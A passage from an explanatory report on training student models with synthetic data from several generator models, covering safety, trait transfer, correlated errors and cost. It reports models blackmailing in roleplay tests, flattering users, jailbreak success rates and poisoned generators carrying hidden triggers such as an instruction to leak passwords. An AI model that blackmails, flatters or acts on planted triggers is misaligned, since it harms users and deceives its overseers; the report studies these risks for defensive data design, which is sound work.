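Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The next table gives the students' perplexity on answers written by people, where lower is better. It also gives the share of harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

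| Student | Data | Perplexity on human text | Harmful answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 8B | None | 8.33 | 38.0% |
| 8B | One small generator | 11.04 | 66.3% |
| 8B | Four small generators | 6.88 | 59.4% |
| 8B | People | 4.34 | 54.5% |
| 70B | None | 5.94 | 14.1% |
| 70B | One small generator | 6.88 | 64.1% |
| 70B | Four small generators | 5.11 | 39.6% |
| 70B | One medium generator | 5.86 | 21.9% |
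| 70B | Four medium generators | 4.42 | 28.8% |
| 70B | One large generator | 5.71 | 30.1% |
| 70B | Four large generators | 4.86 | 50.8% |
| 70B | People | 3.68 | 48.4% |

In all four comparisons, students trained on four sources predicted human text better than those trained on one, and better than the original models. Students trained on data from people did better still.

Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how predictable the students' own writing had become by computing the original Llama model's perplexity on it. For the 8B student, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after training on four and 2.68 after training on human answers. The student's output therefore became slightly more predictable with one source and slightly less so with four, but human data had a much larger effect.

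The effect on variety was also modest. Students trained on four sources scored 1.2 to 2.4 points higher than those trained on one, on a 0-to-100 scale of how little an answer repeats its own wording. Only two of the four differences were statistically significant. Variety of wording across answers rose for the 70B student but fell slightly for the 8B one. The number of sources did not significantly affect variety of meaning.

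### Self-preference

To measure how much a judge favours its own writing, the researchers had the students compare pairs of news summaries written by different models. A summary's score was the probability the student gave to choosing it, with the two probabilities in each pair scaled to add up to 1. Self-preference is the average score of the Llama summaries minus the average score of the other models' summaries, so 0 means no preference.

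The original 8B model had a self-preference of 0.258. Training on one source lowered it to 0.193, training on four lowered it to 0.159, and training on human answers removed it (−0.013). The 70B student's results followed the same order with every size of generator. With medium generators, its self-preference fell from 0.238 before fine-tuning to 0.179 with one source and 0.126 with four. But when the students rated summaries one at a time on a five-point scale, they showed almost no self-preference to begin with. The benefit therefore applies mainly to judges that compare answers in pairs, as many selecting committees do.

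### Why the safety results point both ways

For the jailbreak test, Schaffelder and Gatt combined 40 harmful requests with 28 jailbreak templates to make 1,120 prompts. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table counts ratings of 4 and 5. Every fine-tuned student gave more harmful answers than its original model.

Four small generators did less damage than one, especially for the 70B student, whose rate of harmful answers fell from 64.1% to 39.6%. With medium and large generators, four did more damage than one. The increase was greatest with large generators, from 30.1% to 50.8% harmful answers. On this evidence, a developer who replaced one frontier model with four to make a dataset safer could get a less safe student.

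Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models have more nuanced safety policies, and that these conflict when a dataset mixes them, so the student learns a brittle version. They didn't test this explanation, and it has a gap, because Dolly consists of ordinary questions and creative tasks that the generators would seldom have had reason to refuse.

In the experiment, the single source was always a Llama model, like the students, so moving from one source to four also meant moving to models mostly from other families. The Llama generators also had the least varied wording in each size group. Replacing Llama with any single model from another family might therefore have brought some of the same gains. But model family doesn't explain the safety results by itself. Training on its own answers produced the safest fine-tuned version of the 70B student but the least safe fine-tuned version of the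 8B student.

The researchers also note that they used only LoRA, English text and single questions, tested no student models outside the Llama family, and relied on a Llama model to judge harm without checking its ratings against people's. The four generators also differed in style and safety training, so the experiment shows the effect of a particular mixture more than the effect of diversity in general.

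A study of preference training gives another reason for caution. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 to 8 billion weights on pairs of better and worse answers to safety prompts. The models were safest when each learned from pairs of its own answers, ranked by a reward model. Pairs drawn from a pool of 6 or 11 models made them less safe. Using an answer from GPT-4o or another stronger model as the good example and the trained model's own answer as the bad one was among the least safe methods. All these methods performed about equally on general benchmarks.

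The likely cause is that the two answers in a mixed pair differ in style as well as in safety. A simple classifier could easily separate GPT-4o's answers from the student's, and the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. The student could apparently succeed by learning GPT-4o's style. This problem is specific to preference pairs, and a committee might avoid it by taking both answers in a pair from the same member.

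### Model collapse and its corrections

Interest in using several sources grew partly out of research on model collapse, in which rare expressions disappear as each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. They disappear because a finite sample can miss them by chance. If an expression has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one document, a set of 10,000 generated documents has a 37% chance of lacking it. A model trained on that set may stop using the expression, leaving the next generation no examples to learn from.

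In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the ability to model human text. Other researchers found that wording and sentence structure became less varied over the generations, while meaning changed less.

Later work narrowed the warning. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the decline largely depends on discarding the old data. When each generation adds its output to the original human text instead of replacing it, the errors stay bounded. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that researchers had used "model collapse" to mean several things, some much less alarming than others. Developers normally keep their human text and filter what they generate, so the original experiments describe an extreme case.

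*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports the idea that dissimilar models trained on their pooled outputs degrade less than a single model. *Synthetic Eggs* covers only one round of training, in which four sources reduced an early narrowing of the student's output. It does not show what would happen over many generations.

### How much a committee dilutes a trait

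Suppose four models each write a quarter of the data and only one has an unwanted trait. Let s be the share of the data that this model writes, and let f(s) be the strength of the trait in the student, where 1 is its strength when that model writes everything. If the trait's strength is proportional to the share, f(s) = s and a quarter of the trait remains. If the student picks up most of the trait from the first few examples, more than a quarter remains. If the trait stays weak until the share is large, less than a quarter remains.

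Experiments on mixed data have found more than one of these patterns. In Google DeepMind's mixtures of Gemini and Olmo answers, date confusion rose gradually with Gemini's share, while a small share seemed enough to produce blackmail. Tang and Yen found the opposite pattern for willingness to accept harm, where replacing half of the suspect answers was enough to restore their Qwen student.

Subliminal learning may also need a minimum amount of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took 10,000 number sequences from a generator that preferred a particular animal and replaced some of them with neutral numbers. The student's preference for the animal grew with the share of sequences from the original generator. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) examines noise in sampled text as a reason for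 the large amounts required. The number of examples therefore matters as well as the share, and a generator that wrote a quarter of 500,000 examples could pass on a trait that it would not pass on with only 10,000.

Adding members also adds chances of including a bad one. If each generator has an independent 10% chance of carrying some bad trait, the chance that at least one of four does is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

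The table combines this risk with three possible responses, assuming that each faulty member has a different trait. The expected total is the number of members × 0.1 × the strength of each trait in the student.

| Response | Strength left at a quarter share | Expected total, one generator | Expected total, four generators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Levels off, f(s) = √s | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Proportional, f(s) = s | 25% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
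| Needs a large share, f(s) = s² | 6% | 0.10 | 0.025 |

With a proportional response, a committee leaves the expected amount of bad behaviour unchanged. It replaces a 10% chance of one trait at full strength with a 34% chance of at least one trait at a quarter of full strength. This helps the gardening company if it can tolerate the fertiliser brand in 5% of replies but not in 20%, but it is worse when a single occurrence would be serious, as with a hidden instruction to leak passwords. Weak traits are also easier to miss. In a test of 20 prompts, the chance of never seeing the brand is 1% if it appears in 20% of replies, but 36% if it appears in 5%.

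Opposite traits won't necessarily cancel out either. Zhao and Zhong gave a generator two favourite colours and trained students on numbers it generated. When the two colours had opposing effects on the generator's activations, the student's preference for one colour rose and its preference for the other fell in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for colours with similar effects. Both preferences came from a single generator, so the result may not carry over to a committee, but it is a reason not to count on two biased members balancing each other.

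This arithmetic also depends on how the committee divides the prompts. If one member writes a quarter of the whole dataset but all of the roleplay answers, it may have written nearly all of the examples that matter most for blackmail. Using a router or dividing prompts by subject can cause this imbalance, which random assignment avoids.

### Shared traits and biased selection

Using several generators can't dilute a trait that they all have, because s is then 1. In *Synthetic Eggs*, all twelve models wrote longer answers than people did. People's answers averaged 79 tokens, while the models' averages ranged from 165 to 308, so no combination of the models would have taught a student to be as brief as a person. The 70B student's preference for model-written summaries over human-written ones was also the same, 0.613, after training on one large generator and after training on four. How often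 generators share such traits depends on how similar they are.

Selection can make matters worse. If a judge picks one member's answers for 70% of the prompts, up from a 25% share without selection, the committee becomes little better than a single generator. This could easily happen if the judge comes from the same family as one of the members.

A biased judge can also strengthen a trait that is weak in every member. Suppose each of four generators flatters the user in 20% of its answers, independently of the others. With a random split, 20% of the training data contains flattery. If the judge always prefers a flattering answer when there is one, the share becomes

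1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

A judge that always rejected flattery would keep a flattering answer only when all four members had written one, which happens for 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of prompts. Selection therefore strongly reduces traits that the judge can recognise and penalises, and amplifies those it rewards. For traits that the judge can't detect, a developer can at least limit how many winning answers come from any one member, though this sometimes means keeping the second-best answer.

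## How different the available generators are

Models from different companies can still share the trait a developer wants to dilute, as the twelve models in *Synthetic Eggs* did with their long answers. How alike two models seem also depends on what one compares, since they may write in recognisably different styles but make the same mistakes, or use similar wording but behave differently under pressure. Researchers have measured similar wording and similar mistakes in detail, but a committee's success depends most on whether its members share the unwanted trait.

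### Wording

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. Between different models, the average similarity of answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose average similarity was 0.81, both opened a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

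*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that that comparison was too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. The researchers picked out pairs of the original answers, from 43 of the models, that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, the original threshold for strong similarity, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm sorted the ideas.

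Some of the effect remains, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, but that figure comes from answers by the same model. The averages for different models start at about the same level as those for pairs with different ideas, so they are weak evidence that the models produce similar ideas. The models do repeat certain ideas, since 90% of the original metaphors about time mentioned a river. However, people have used that image since antiquity, and neither study had human answers for comparison.

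*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 23 open models with about three human answers to each of 390 prompts in 13 languages. Similarity averaged 0.857 between two answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore closed about half the gap between one model and several people. The few pairs of models that scored as more varied than people all included a very small model whose text broke down outside English, so gibberish can also produce a low similarity score.

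Models can share ideas and still have a recognisable style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several frontier models to name the developer behind single stories, news articles and opinion pieces, without a list of candidates. The three best were right for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Their explanations mentioned Gemini's invented sources and quotes in news articles, and GPT's tendency to point out gaps in the evidence. A committee of generators could dilute Gemini's habit of inventing sources, even if the two models' answers scored high for similarity.

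### Mistakes

Shared mistakes are more serious than shared phrasing, because the student learns them as facts and a judge that makes the same mistakes won't reject them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this overlap is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, and by about 7 in a second collection of 349 models.

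Later studies also found that model family makes a modest difference. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using two kinds of probe (simple classifiers that extract a model's judgment from its activations). The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

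| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

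p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models from one family each accept 30% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The share of false claims that both accept is then 16.6%. Using models from different families, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that share to 14.5%. Staying within one family but using models that each accept only 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%. Pairing models across families also made little difference in Gorbett and colleagues' data, where the share of false claims accepted by both models changed from 9.8% to 8.9% with one probe and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. A developer who adds a less accurate model for variety may therefore end up with more shared errors.

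Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlations into an effective number of independent members:

effective members = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If k models make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. Five models provided 90% of that, and at this correlation adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. The formula applies most directly to a panel of judges in a selecting committee. The members of a split committee don't vote, but if their errors are correlated, a false belief in one member's share of the data is still likely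 to turn up in the others' shares.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each get half the questions wrong, and no two of them have correlated errors. All three could still fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen ran 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. On such problems, a committee that selects from the models' answers has no correct answer to choose.

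The overlap can be greater in a narrow field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that correlations between models on a general benchmark will hold for specialised prompts.

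### Values

Studies of models' values seem to contradict one another. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave five American and five Chinese models multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each option expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the correlations for pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

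In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found much more disagreement among twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The models' answers diverged strongly on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

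Both results can be true. A profile averages over thousands of choices, so two models that choose security equally often will match even if they choose it in different dilemmas. Each person answered only about 110 questions, which makes the human profiles noisier and exaggerates the contrast with models. The other study used requests designed to force a conflict, so models probably disagree less often on everyday prompts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) also found that models rely on different basic moral concerns, and that these differences grow with capability. Models' mistakes, however, become more alike as the models improve.

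Comparing generators' general values is a poor substitute for testing the trait itself. In the open replication of Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemma 4 31B blackmailed in nearly every run and Qwen3.5 9B in 2% of runs. A developer could not have predicted that gap from value profiles as similar as the ones Huang and colleagues found.

### Shared ancestry under different brands

Two models with different brand names may still be alike because they descend from the same base model, because they learned from the same web text, or because one of them trained on the other's output.

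Training on the same text can make models' predictions similar. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models 250 short texts to continue and measured how far the models' 20 likeliest next tokens overlapped, after subtracting the overlap expected from common words. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.17, fine-tuned models and their base models scored 0.33, and models trained separately on identical text scored 0.35, although they shared no weights. Each of the last two groups had only three pairs, but models from another organisation that had used the same text also scored 0.35. Most developers use overlapping crawls of the web, so some similarity is likely even between models from companies that have never used each other's models.

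Evidence that AI developers train on rivals' output has grown during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A joint advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and names GPT, Gemini and Grok as sources alongside Claude.

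The models' writing fits these reports. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT. A detector may name a famous developer because it can't identify the real one, but one of the three correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5, and all three reported Claude's dry wit far more often in Kimi K3 than in older Kimi models. A committee of Claude, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would therefore perhaps write largely in one style. Nobody has shown that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also share Claude's deeper traits, but student models do pick up such traits from their generators, so a developer shouldn't count these three models as independent members.

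Some brands may be selling the same model under different names. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked 165 commercially available models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a colour. Models produce some answers far more often than others, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. The fingerprint of Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, was indistinguishable from that of an open Qwen model. Kim and colleagues had already noticed that an older Palmyra model and Google's text-unicorn gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no public explanation.

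### Choosing the members

A developer can start by listing each candidate generator's base model, its known training data, and any models whose output it reportedly trained on. The list needs to include the student too, because subliminal learning is strongest between closely related models. Tests can fill some of the gaps in these records. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the weights of open models with compatible designs. In its benchmarks, this distinguished a model's true descendants from unrelated models and from models that had only trained on its output. The method can therefore identify a candidate that shares weights with the student, but not one that learned from another model's output.

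Bruckner's fingerprint needs only text answers and cost $0.21 per model. It identified a model's family correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, so a match is worth investigating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Without evidence to the contrary, it's safest to count candidates with a common ancestor as one generator.

The developer can next compare the candidates' errors on its own prompts. The gardening company could take 300 questions with known answers and record each candidate's error rate, how often each pair gives the same wrong answer, and how often all of them fail. It should drop the least accurate candidates first, since accuracy affects shared errors more than model family does. If every remaining candidate wrongly gives overwatering as the cause of yellow leaves when the plant lacks nitrogen, the company needs an expert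 to write those answers. A few hundred questions give only a rough estimate of how often all the candidates fail together. In Chen's test, 17 failures out of 330 were compatible with a true rate from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Finally, the developer runs the same trait tests on every remaining candidate and compares the scores. If two generators flatter the user in 20% and 22% of their answers, mixing their data will barely reduce the flattery, even if they come from different families. Pairing the first with one that flatters in 4% would help far more. For traits that nobody has thought to test, the developer has to rely mainly on ancestry, which is a good reason to prefer a generator with a documented history over a slightly better one without it.

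## What a committee of generators costs

Once a developer has found several generators with different traits, the remaining objection is cost. Alex Cloud, who led the first study of subliminal learning, told VentureBeat that a diverse committee of generators "might be prohibitively expensive". The expense depends on which models are used and how much each one writes. Splitting the prompts among four models can cost less than using one, but having four frontier models each write a long solution to every problem can triple the bill.

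### The claim at its strongest

Cloud gave no figures, and the remark concerned only subliminal learning. Cloud also proposed a cheaper remedy, which is to use different base models for the generator and the student. This costs nothing extra and removes most of the risk of subliminal learning, but it does much less to prevent the transfer of traits that leave hints in ordinary text, such as the favourable views of Catholicism and Stalin in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*. A developer worried about such traits still has a reason to work out what a committee would cost.

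Zhang and colleagues, who built the router that assigns each prompt to one generator, make the strongest case against having every generator answer every prompt. They call this practice "costly and impractical", since the cost rises in proportion to the number of generators. With 100,000 prompts and 20 generators, the developer pays for two million answers and throws away 1.9 million.

The cost of a committee of generators depends on which models it uses and how long their answers are. Two million 300-token gardening replies cost $58 if models with 8 billion weights write them at the prices from the fixed-budget study. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, they cost $25,600, or about $808,000 if each answer contains 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

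### A formula for each design

Let cᵢ be the cost of one answer from member i, which is its input tokens times its input price plus its output tokens times its output price. As before, N is the number of prompts, J the cost of judging and F the cost of filtering.

In a split committee, member i answers a share wᵢ of the prompts, and the cost is

C = N × Σ wᵢcᵢ + J + F

The shares add up to 1, so the cost of the writing is a weighted average of what each member would cost if it did all of it. Adding a member that is cheaper than the average lowers that cost.

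In a selecting committee, every member answers every prompt:

C = N × Σ cᵢ + Jₖ + F

Here Jₖ is the cost of choosing among k answers. A judge that compares two answers at a time needs k − 1 comparisons per prompt to run a knockout, or k(k − 1)/2 to compare every pair. A committee of four needs three or six comparisons, and a committee of 20 needs 19 or 190. An automatic test, such as a proof checker, brings Jₖ close to zero.

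A merging committee adds a model that reads the prompt and all the drafts before it writes the final answer:

C = N × [Σ cᵢ + (t_in + Σ tᵢ) × q_in + t_final × q_out] + J + F

Here t_in is the length of the prompt, tᵢ is the length of member i's draft, t_final is the length of the final answer, and q_in and q_out are the merging model's input and output prices.

Part of the cost of a committee that selects the best answer comes from generating several answers to choose from, rather than from using different models. Many developers with a single generator already sample several answers to each prompt and keep the best. Banerjee and colleagues had one model write two candidates for every prompt. Taking each candidate from a different model would have cost no more if the models were equally priced.

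Zhang and colleagues' router needs almost as few answers as a split committee, because only the prompts used to train it go to every generator. With a training sample of 2,500, their example of 100,000 prompts and 20 generators takes 147,500 answers, instead of the two million needed if every generator answered every prompt. The saving is smaller for small datasets. For 10,000 prompts and 15 generators, the size of their mathematics experiment, the router needs 45,000 answers, 4.5 times as many as a random split.

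The router also sent over 95% of prompts to smaller generators, so a routed committee can be cheaper than the strongest model alone. Each student needs its own router for each kind of task, but the developer can reuse the same sample of answers by scoring it again for each new student. Sometimes a suitable sample is already public. Zhang and colleagues took their general instruction data from a public collection that already had every generator's answer to each prompt, and they built a similar mathematics set, with answers from 15 models, for others to use.

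### Four small generators in place of one

Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness dataset cost $1,068, of which only $16 went to writing. Suppose four models with 8 billion weights each, all at the same price, replace the single generator.

The table shows the cost of each design with the original 32 votes per comparison and with one vote. Each member of a selecting committee is assumed to cost as much as the original generator. A judge that ranks all four answers at once reads twice as much as before and writes a verdict of the same length. In the merging committee, Qwen3 32B reads 1,000 tokens per prompt and writes two versions of 150 tokens each, so the judge still has a pair to compare.

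| Design | Writing and merging | Total with 32 votes | Total with one vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One generator | $16 | $1,068 | $48 |
| Split committee | $16 | $1,068 | $48 |
| Selecting, all four ranked at once | $62 | $1,393 | $104 |
| Selecting, knockout | $62 | $3,220 | $161 |
| Selecting, every pair compared | $62 | $6,378 | $260 |
| Merging committee | $162 | $1,215 | $195 |

The split committee costs the same as one generator. Having all four models answer everything adds only $47 to the cost of writing the answers. The total cost grows sixfold only if the developer both compares every pair of answers and keeps all 32 votes.

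That combination makes little sense, because a developer could have four generators answer every prompt and compare each pair of answers once for $260, about a quarter of the original bill for one generator. Single votes are noisier, but each answer is in three comparisons, so one bad vote matters less than it would if the answer were compared only once. For preference training, the developer should still avoid pairing answers from different generators, because such pairs made student models less safe in earlier experiments.

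The same pattern holds on a larger scale for rephrasing web pages. Four generators the size of FinePhrase's, each rephrasing every page, would cost about $118,000 before any judging, compared with roughly $700,000 for REWIRE's single large generator.

### A million long reasoning answers

The objection is much stronger when the generators are frontier models and the answers are long. Suppose a developer needs solutions to a million hard problems, each with a 500-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer.

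Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google Cloud charges $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and $3 and $15 for Gemini 4 Neon. The price tracker ModelIndex lists OpenAI's own rate for GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 and $40 in *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Generator | Cost per answer | Cost of a million answers |
|---|---:|---:|
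| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.4040 | $404,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.4040 | $404,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.2020 | $202,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $0.1515 | $151,500 |

Two Gemini models probably share many traits, so Neon is only a stand-in for a fourth developer's model at a similar price. The next table combines the four. Where a model chooses among the answers, the judge is Gemini 4 Hydrogen ($1.50 and $7.50), which reads all four solutions and writes 500 tokens.

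| Design | Writing | Selecting or merging | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 alone | $404,000 | none | $404,000 |
| Split committee | $290,375 | none | $290,375 |
| Selecting, automatic test | $1,161,500 | almost nothing | $1,161,500 |
| Selecting, one vote by Hydrogen | $1,161,500 | $64,500 | $1,226,000 |
| Merging by Fable 5.2 | $1,161,500 | $724,000 | $1,885,500 |

Whether a split committee saves money depends on which single generator it replaces. It costs 28% less than Fable 5.2 alone, because two of the other members cost at most half as much as Fable 5.2. It costs nearly twice as much as Neon alone.

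Selecting costs about three times as much as using Fable 5.2 alone, but less than sampling four answers from Fable 5.2 and keeping the best, which would cost $1,616,000 before judging. Repeated voting would again cost the most, at over $2 million for 32 votes by Hydrogen. The judge would also need a check for favouring the two Gemini members.

Merging is the most expensive design in the table and the least attractive, because merging long, finished solutions severely degraded the student's performance in Yun and colleagues' experiment. Their step-by-step method worked far better but costs even more. With four partial solutions to extend at each step, four members would write up to 16 continuations for each one kept in the final solution. At these prices, the writing alone could cost nearly $4.6 million, and the members would also have to reread the growing solution at every step.

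When an automatic test can recognise a correct answer, the developer can send each problem to one member at random and pass it to another only if the answer fails. Suppose every member solves 60% of the problems it receives, regardless of which others have failed. The average problem then takes 1.62 answers, the total cost falls from $1,161,500 to about $472,000, and 97% of the problems end up with a correct solution. Each correct solution costs 48 cents, compared with 67 cents for Fable 5.2 alone at the same success rate. The saving comes from the cheaper members, and it would be smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same problems.

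Batch processing, in which the answers arrive later, can halve all these costs. Google charges half price for it, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) reports the same discount for OpenAI's model, and Anthropic offered it on the previous version of Fable.

List prices are also an unreliable guide because they change and because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Gemini 4 Carbon cost half as much until a promotion ended on 30 November, and Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. A model that needs 5,000 output tokens costs the same as one that needs 10,000 at half the price per token. It therefore makes sense to run a few hundred of the actual prompts through each candidate and compare the charges.

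The choice of models can affect the cost more than their number does. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the small GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so it could write the same million answers for $12,100. Four models at that price could each answer every problem for about an eighth of what Fable 5.2 costs alone, provided they can solve the problems.

### Testing, hosting and weaker members

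Some costs, most importantly testing, depend on the number of members and hardly at all on the number of tokens. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the danger of poisoned data is greater when the generator is a third party's model with undisclosed training data. A planted instruction can have no effect until a particular phrase triggers it. Each new member gives an attacker another way in, so a developer has to test every one.

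A basic test needn't cost much. In the open replication of Google DeepMind's experiments, generating 20,000 answers and training one small student on them cost about $33. Doing this for four candidate generators would cost about $132, which is eight times the cost of writing the helpfulness dataset but very little compared with the cost of a million answers from a frontier model. Larger students cost more to train, and the staff time to design the tests and read the results may cost more than the computing.

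Hosting matters mainly for open models. The generator in the fixed-budget study was a version of Llama that no company offered as a paid service, so Banerjee and colleagues used the price of an ordinary Llama model of the same size. A developer would have to rent processors to run that exact generator. Four small models can take turns on the same processors, which adds setup work but little computing time, while four very large models may each need a different arrangement of machines.

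Different generators can usually share a prompt, at least for simple rephrasing. In the generator comparison from *BeyondWeb* (2025), Maini and colleagues gave every model the same rephrasing prompt and saw no need to tune it for each family. Work with tools takes more adaptation. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra can call tools through only one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, according to TrustList. Developers who collect long reasoning could also face unexpected charges, because Google bills for answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the connection times out before the request finishes.

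A weaker member's failed answers can add to its cost. If a share yᵢ of member i's answers survives filtering, each usable one costs cᵢ/yᵢ. Suppose 90% of Fable 5.2's solutions are correct and only 50% of Neon's are. A correct solution then costs 45 cents from Fable 5.2 and 30 cents from Neon, so the weaker model is still cheaper. However, the filter doesn't remove correct answers that explain the solution badly.

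Such losses may show up in the student. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) compared data from one generator with a mixture from four on two telecommunications tests. After fine-tuning alone, the student trained on the mixture did worse, scoring 68.0 and 42.0 compared with 72.0 and 59.0. After a further 100 steps of reinforcement learning it did better, scoring 75.0 on both tests compared with 65.2 and 72.9. The mixture also used prompts tailored to different kinds of source, so the extra generators may not account for all of the improvement. But a developer who can't afford the reinforcement learning might pay for a committee and get a worse model.

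### Permission to use the answers

Commercial models come with contractual restrictions as well as fees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A narrow gardening assistant may not count as a competitor, but a general chatbot probably does. The developer needs permission from the owner of every model in the committee, because it trains one model on all their answers. With four providers, the strictest contract effectively governs the whole dataset.

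Even a small input can restrict how a developer may use the resulting dataset. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, several of them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But they planned to release their data for non-commercial use only, because the short character descriptions that seeded the conversations came from a collection with that restriction.

Disputes over distillation became much sharper in 2026, when Anthropic and, in September, the American security agencies made accusations against Chinese companies. Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*, quotes the agencies' advisory as recognising distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". The agencies object to secret collection on an industrial scale to copy restricted capabilities, which is quite different from openly buying answers under a suitable contract. Still, a million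 long solutions would be about a sixteenth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic complained about, so a provider may well ask what they are for.

Providers can also change which model answers. Finout, which sells cloud cost-tracking software, reports that Claude Fable 5 screens for distillation attempts and passes suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes similar rerouting in Fable 5.2 for cybersecurity and biology. Part of a dataset could therefore come from a model that the developer never tested. Recording which model wrote each answer costs nothing and makes answers from untested models easy to remove.

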